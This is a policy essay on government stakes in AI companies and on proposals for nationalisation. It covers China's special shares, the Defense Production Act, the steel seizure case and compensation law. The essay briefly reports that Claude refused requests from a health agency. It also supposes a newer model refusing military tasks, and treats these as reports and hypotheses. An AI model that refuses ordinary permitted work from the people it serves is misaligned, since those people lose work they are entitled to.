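The government had taken direct stakes in 12 companies by 20 February 2026, according to *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026). *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) put the number at 40 in November, citing the Cato Institute.

The number of government stakes depends on what counts as a stake. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that some announced deals, including nine in quantum computing, one of them with IBM, were closer to outlines than signed agreements. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* describes seven more companies in the AI supply chain that had signed only letters of intent at the time. Government agencies report their holdings in different ways, and the fullest public list comes from a think tank, the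 Council on Foreign Relations.

Chips and critical minerals account for more than 80 per cent of the money invested, according to Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake*. The case for investing in minerals is strong. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, in April and October 2025, and private investors had seen little profit in mining them in America. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought shares in the American rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee probably did more than the shares to keep the mine in business, because without it China could cut prices until its competitors closed.

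### Shares in AI firms

In June 2026, Trump told reporters about a plan for AI companies in which "pieces could be given to the American public", a goal that has little to do with securing supply. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year.

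In July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to the US government, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the government votes and board seats.

Jonathan Hillman, who maintains the Council on Foreign Relations' list, uses two tests for government stakes taken for security reasons. The technology should matter strategically, and private investors should be underfunding it. Frontier AI fails the second test because investors have given frontier AI companies enormous sums, though it does matter strategically. Mallaby adds that the United States has several leading AI companies, so losing OpenAI probably wouldn't matter much.

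He suspects that Altman had a different motive. OpenAI was losing money and planning to sell shares to the public, and investors might value it more highly if they thought the government would help it win customers. Hillman has called such a government stake political insurance, according to his host, Rebecca Patterson. These are guesses about motive, but Intel's experience makes them plausible.

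The argument for sharing wealth is more serious. If AI replaces many workers, the owners of AI companies could become much richer while other people's wages fall. But a 5 per cent public stake would do little to offset this. Press reports in June valued OpenAI at $850 billion, so 5 per cent of it would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Adding 5 per cent of Anthropic, at the $1.4 trillion valuation it hopes to reach, would raise this to about $330. Mallaby estimates that 5 per cent of the 12 largest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, would give each citizen under 18 a one-time sum of a little less than $20,000, which would be useful but would not replace the earnings from a career.

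A public fund would also take time to build. Alaska's oil fund began in 1976 and paid its first dividend six years later. In 2025 it paid each resident about $1,000. Alaska receives new oil money every year, whereas a single donation of shares would have to grow by itself.

The government does not appear to have since taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. A bill in the House of Representatives to renew the Defense Production Act would give the government's existing stakes a legal framework. That could make later deals easier, but it would not oblige an AI company to hand over shares.

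### Owner, regulator and customer

Reason's *Trump has used taxpayer money to purchase stakes in dozens of companies* (2026) quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who objects to making the government "an investor, customer, regulator, and political patron". If the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, the June export order would have helped a company it partly owned against a competitor, and even a fair decision would have looked suspicious.

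Altman's suggestion that every leading company give the same percentage would reduce this problem. But the government would still lose money if it delayed all the leading companies' models for safety reasons, and it would gain if its rules held back start-ups or free open-weight models.

A defender of public stakes could reply that the government already has an interest in company profits because it taxes them at 21 per cent. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the tax also applies to a company's competitors and so gives officials no financial reason to favour one company over another, whereas a shareholding does. The value of a holding also changes daily, and politicians can boast about the gains, as Trump did with Intel.

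Favouritism can also affect which companies get money in the first place. Hillman defends the quantum deals partly because the government chose nine companies instead of one, and because quantum computers might one day break common encryption. Mallaby doubts that private money is so scarce, since Google alone spends almost $1 billion a year on quantum research. Officials could answer such doubts by publishing the criteria for each deal and the names of the companies they rejected.

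Klaassen complains that the recent stakes have no exit strategy. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government took about 60 per cent of General Motors and 92 per cent of the insurer AIG, under programmes that Congress had approved, and sold its last shares within about five years. It lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors, but its aim was to prevent a collapse. It is much harder to say when Intel will no longer need support. A large sale could also lower Intel's share price, because investors might think the government was abandoning the company.

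Hillman would put the holdings in a fund that has some protection from politics and could sell the shares gradually. He also makes the best argument for owning shares. When taxpayers rescue a company with grants or loans, they bear much of the loss if it fails but gain little if it succeeds. When the government rescued the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it received options on the company's shares and later made a good profit on them. This argument is convincing for a company that needs public money, but OpenAI was offering a gift and was not asking for a grant.

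Some supporters on the left care more about power than money. The Nation (2026) describes the debate as being about whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public discussion. Sanders's plan would provide that say, unlike shares such as the government's in Intel, but whichever administration was in office would exercise it. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that Trump's stakes have made it harder for Republicans to object when Democrats want control of company boards.

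### China's special shares and state funds

In China the overlap between owner and regulator is deliberate. In November 2013 the Communist Party proposed testing "special management shares" in state media companies that were becoming more commercial. Officials later applied the idea to private internet companies. In 2020 a firm linked to the country's internet regulator bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social network, for about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million). In 2021 a similar firm took 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

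The rights attached to these shares matter far more than their size:

| Holding | Economic share | Board seat | Special powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | None | Free vote on three kinds of proposal |
| US Steel, 2025 | None | One | Veto over some closures, moving jobs abroad and other decisions |
| Weibo's Chinese operating company, 2020 | 1% | One | Veto over some content and financing decisions |
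| Sanders's plan for AI firms, 2026 | 50% | Yes | Half of the votes |

The Chinese shares began as a way to control news and video, so they are better suited to deciding what an app may show than to directing AI research. For chips and AI, Beijing relies more on investment funds. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Cities invest as well. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised money from city-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in 2025.

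Rules give officials more direct control. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Officials must also give equal weight to development and security under the measures. Unlike the American testing framework, the Chinese rules are public and compulsory, though they mainly concern political content.

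### Why Beijing steers its AI firms

The Cairo Review argues that China has little need to seize private companies because it already has so many ways to direct them. China's latest five-year plan calls for model evaluation, national monitoring of computing power and government purchases of computing services. The agency that oversees the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to build data centres and support open-source AI. A private AI company that wants computing power and customers therefore has good reasons to follow the state's priorities, even if no official sits on its board.

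Seizure could also drive away the top AI engineers Beijing needs, who want high pay, interesting work and the freedom to try things quickly. If a state-owned laboratory lost them, or made them spend their time reporting to officials, it could fall behind even with more chips. Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and letting researchers move between companies and institutes. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirms that private companies are an important part of the economy.

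These documents show that Beijing values private companies and their engineers, but not that it considered taking over an AI company and decided against it for this reason. It may have seen no need to. Recent history gives the argument more support. Investors became wary after a harsh campaign against internet companies that began in 2020, and the government spent years trying to restore confidence. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

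The Cairo Review expects Beijing to take tougher measures if an indispensable AI company resisted its guidance, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, it says, officials would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over computing power. Officials can also restrict travel. Press reports in 2025 said that they had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such restrictions can keep engineers in the country but can't make them work as well as before.

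## Proposals for a national AI project or nationalisation

The Chinese government has mostly steered its AI companies without seizing them. In the United States, several writers and one official commission have proposed going further, with a national AI project or nationalisation. Some want this for security reasons, to stay ahead of China or keep dangerous models away from thieves. Others want the public to own a technology that they think companies will misuse or fail to sustain. These aims can conflict, since a project that protects its secrets well is hard for the public to supervise.

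### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American national security establishment would take charge of the most advanced AI research. He expected that sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site and the country would rush to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He thought the project might be a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, or resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He did not think officials would have to confiscate anything.

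By December 2026 officials had become closely involved, as he predicted, but no such project existed. The NSA was testing unreleased models, and an export order had led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days. The leading researchers still worked for competing companies, though, and private investors still paid for the data centres. His forecast has two years left.

One objection to these proposals is that militaries rarely take over the industries they depend on. Every air force needs electricity and jet engines, but governments buy them from companies and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. If AI is a similar input, the armed forces need to protect only their own data and tools. This argument is weaker for a model that is dangerous on its own, because someone who steals the weights doesn't need the military's additions.

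### The commission's proposal and a design for a project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the equipment they need. It did not propose state ownership. Congress has not created the programme. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which leaves AI companies in private hands. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to build AI tools for science at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

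Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but describes how to make such a project safer. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in the computing power used for training, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

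Either staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. This would correct a weakness of the original Manhattan Project, which continued without anyone having to justify it again after the German threat had gone. The board's independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether the president could dismiss them.

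### An allied partnership

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with its allies and the leading companies. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the costs and those that contribute more get earlier access and more of the technology. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

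Belfield ranks three ways of organising frontier AI, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private companies | US government project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one researcher's judgements. Although the researcher favours a large state role, they rank a purely American project first only on security, and last on three of the other six properties.

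The allied partnership ranks last on feasibility, and events since 2024 have made it look harder. Belfield expected frontier AI to become so expensive that companies would welcome government money, but Anthropic alone has since committed hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies still have something to offer, because ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan are essential to making advanced chips. But an American letter cut off allies' access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, so they would want firm guarantees before paying for a share.

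### Nationalisation for the public's benefit

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They argue that the leading companies may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and compete with free ones. Their case has little to do with China. Under this plan, national laboratories would do the research, and the data centres would run like public water or electricity utilities. The resulting models could be open to inspection and free of advertising. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

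The proposal would be much cheaper than buying a successful company, and the government would not have to force out owners who wanted to keep their business. But it depends on a collapse that has not happened, and Anthropic's revenue has grown strongly since the essay appeared. Schneier and Sanders also value the companies chiefly for their talented scientists and engineers, yet they would bring these employees' pay into line with the civil service and accept that some would leave. If the companies had failed, these employees would have fewer places to work, but a foreign laboratory or a surviving competitor could still hire the best of them.

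Public laboratories could also exist alongside private ones, as Sitaraman and Pascal propose. That would test whether the government can build good models before it takes responsibility for private companies' models.

### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to direct AI companies without a new law would probably start with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven parts, or titles. In 1953 it renewed three of them and let four expire, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. These three remain:

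- Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials.
- Title III lets the government pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, such as collecting information about an industry and arranging voluntary agreements among companies.

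The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a scarcity test for Title I, under which the president must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the country's defence needs can't be met without real hardship in the civilian market. The statute itself applies this test to controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market, so an ordinary priority order may not have to pass it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might use the allocation power to take most of the available computing capacity, stopping frontier training outside its own project without taking over any company. Whether a court would allow that is disputed.

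President Biden used the act more mildly in October 2023. His executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. It did not require any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting rule suits the security problem well, because officials can't judge a danger they don't know about. But the order stretched a wartime production law by using it to get information about software when nothing was in short supply. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for economic intervention.

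The act's future is uncertain. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August, a draft spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension. The final law was signed on 2 September and funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension probably ends that day too. Officials are treating the act as in force. For example, the Department of the Interior relies on Title I in its *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on 4 December.

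If the act lapses again, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The power to arrange voluntary agreements does not expire, and it may be useful for AI safety because it can protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate at the government's request.

A House bill would renew the act for five years and limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The limit would be modest because presidents often declare national emergencies.

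### Why retraining a model differs from supplying steel

An order under Title I of the Defense Production Act mainly changes which customer is served first. If a mill has promised 1,000 tonnes of steel plate to carmakers and the Navy orders 200 tonnes of the same plate under Title I, the mill makes the Navy's plate first, at its usual price, and the carmakers wait. For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be to run the Pentagon's requests first when computing power is short.

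Retraining is a different demand because the government would be asking for a product the company doesn't sell. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Officials could reply that Anthropic already trains a special version of Claude for the government, so training another is part of its normal business. That reply is reasonable for small adjustments, but less convincing for removing behaviour the company deliberately trained into the model.

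The order would also be hard to write and enforce. A naval inspector can measure the thickness and strength of a steel plate, but nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities. Officials therefore could not specify a Claude that is equally capable but never refuses, or easily prove that a company had failed to deliver one. The company could also argue that the principles it trains into a model are its own expression, protected by the First Amendment, which courts have not settled. Even a valid order would bind only the company, and its engineers could resign.

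### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, hours before a strike that threatened supplies for the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. Truman relied on his general powers as president, not on a statute. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government's lawyers called that procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

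The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. In his view, a president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action, an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent, and the least when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman's seizure fell into the last category because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and rejected the idea.

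A president who seized an AI company by executive order would be in a similar position, since Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it was written for factories, and nobody has tested whether it covers an AI model.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, John Allard assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to get what it wants. That is probably true if Congress supports it. After *Youngstown*, though, a president who wants to nationalise an AI company would normally have to persuade Congress first, which would at least force a public debate.

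### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at market value. At valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI and $1.4 trillion for Anthropic, buying both companies would cost $2.25 trillion, or roughly 30 per cent of annual federal spending.

A government that took over an AI company temporarily would still have to compensate its owners, and could owe them money for customers who left in the meantime. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners compensation for the customers they had lost, as well as rent for the building. In another case, the government had to cover losses from running a coal mine it had seized to prevent a strike.

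Officials could instead copy a model's weights and leave the company with the original. This might also count as a taking, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. Officials also could not safely threaten a company until its value fell and then buy it at the lower price, since courts try to ignore price changes caused by the planned taking. Those changes would be hard to separate from an ordinary fall in the market.

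Rules that leave the owners in place cost governments much less than nationalisation. Courts usually decide that the government owes no compensation for such rules, after weighing the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the type of government action. This gives governments a financial reason to control companies through many small measures.

### The case for centralising

Better protection against theft is the strongest security argument for a single project. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government can run background checks and use its spies to learn what foreign spies are planning. But it can provide much of this help without owning the company, as the Pentagon already does when it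 gives private contractors security clearances and inspects their sites. Putting every leading researcher and model in one place would also give a single well-placed spy access to far more than any company holds today.

A merger might also reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, five equally matched teams that don't know anyone's capability have a 60 per cent chance of disaster when capability has a weight of 1 and enmity is 0.5. If four are American and merge, two teams are left and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger alarms the other country so much that enmity rises to 1, the risk falls only to 50 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative.

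Supporters of a national project also argue, as Ben Thompson does, that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But voters can judge only what they know about, and the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept even Congress from overseeing it. A secret AI project would be answerable to the public only if some elected representatives could inspect it and stop it.

### Power, rivals and competition

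A national project could give its leaders unusual power over their own country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and some attempts to seize power have failed because enough of those people refused. An AI system that does these people's work will refuse only if someone has trained it to. If the government owned the only advanced model and decided what it would refuse, it could remove that check without persuading thousands of people. Belfield gives this as a reason to include allied governments, each of which could object.

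A private company that controlled the only advanced model would be just as dangerous as a government that did, and it would not face elections. The danger comes from having a single model that no outsider can inspect. Several competing developers, public or private, provide some protection, as do records that courts and Congress can examine.

Even if China never attacks a data centre, an American takeover of AI companies could prompt it to start the national project that the takeover was meant to beat. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA and that Chinese analysts see this as proof that Washington will put security ahead of a company's values. American analysts often make a similar mistake when they assume that Chinese AI companies are already effectively state-owned. The article argues that Beijing might take firmer control of those companies if there were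 evidence that American companies had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private ones.

Adam Thierer's R Street Institute essay makes the economic case against government control. He describes markets as discovering which ideas work through constant competition among companies and products. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He has a good example in the history of microchips, where the Air Force backed molecular engineering while companies developed the integrated circuit mostly with their own money.

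The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample, because the Army paid for several methods at once. It could do this because it had one clear goal and almost unlimited money. Nobody can define a single goal for AI that would suit hospitals, programmers and the armed forces. Thierer also worries, reasonably, about free speech, since people ask AI models about politics and a government that owned the models would have an interest in the answers.

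### Allard's scenario

Allard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, thinks coercion could leave the government owning a company that is no longer at the frontier. He calls his scenario a thought experiment and says the events are invented but the mechanisms are real.

In one scenario, the government first uses a priority order to get a company's existing AI model on its own terms. Within a year that model is out of date. The government asks for the newest one and finds that it refuses some military tasks. After a legal fight, the company has to retrain it. Employees work more slowly and cautiously, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts in return for seats on the board. Classified work and extra procedures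 slow the company further, customers move to competitors, and another company or country takes the lead.

The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model the government obtains soon goes out of date | Strong: models six months old or less bring in most of Anthropic's revenue |
| A newer model refuses government tasks | Some: Claude refused requests from a health agency that was using the ordinary version |
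| The company has to retrain the model | None |
| Staff slow down | None in public |
| Senior researchers leave | Some: about a dozen people left Google over Project Maven |
| Investors and customers leave | Mostly contrary: Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the year of its disputes with the government |
| The government rescues the company and joins its board | None in AI, though governments have rescued carmakers and banks |
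| The lead passes to others | Plausible: several competitors are only months behind |

The evidence against Allard's scenario is not decisive. Anthropic resisted the government in 2026 and mostly kept its independence, so its staff had a reason to stay and its customers could expect the disputes to pass. A company that had lost such disputes might have done worse. But the scenario also depends on the company having weak finances, and Anthropic's have turned out stronger than Allard assumed.

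His point about staff has better support. Much of a laboratory's success depends on knowledge that its researchers have never written down, so officials can't seize it. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still had not caught up with the best American companies. If high pay and good researchers were not enough for Meta, a government that paid less and attracted fewer good researchers would probably struggle.

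Allard also gives the best argument against his own scenario. AI companies are trying to automate their research. A company that depends on 200 researchers is hard to coerce because the researchers can leave, but one that depends on 15 executives and a lot of AI would be much easier to control. A government might therefore get what it wants by waiting. Automation would also make concentrated power more dangerous, because fewer people would be able to refuse.

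### Soft nationalisation and Thierer's objection

Many analysts expect the government to gain control of AI companies without owning them. The government mostly wants specific things, such as early warning of dangerous abilities, reliable military access and a way to keep models from China, and there is a separate legal tool for each. The Cairo Review predicts that AI companies will become like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

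The article names four events that could push Washington further:

- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold
- officials learn too late about a major advance
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- China makes a breakthrough

The first and third had partly happened by late 2026, and the government had responded with testing and contracts. Some people who expect superintelligence soon think legal and financial obstacles to full nationalisation would disappear once leaders took the danger seriously. That is possible, since Congress moved quickly after Hiroshima. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" among the possible responses to superintelligence.

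Thierer rejects both soft and hard nationalisation. He uses "soft" mainly for government shareholdings and profit-sharing, and argues that both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He would rely on general regulations and broad taxes instead. His objection works well against shareholdings, which do little for security, but less well against safety testing. Testing a model for hacking ability leaves the company free to choose its products, and competition alone won't protect a hospital from a model that someone else released.

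Another weakness of soft nationalisation is that it can avoid the checks on an outright takeover. A takeover would normally need a vote in Congress and payment to the owners, and its opponents would know what to challenge in court. Letters, contract terms and informal requests can together give the government similar control without any of these. The June export order ended before a judge could rule on it, and outsiders still can't tell whether the NSA is delaying new models.
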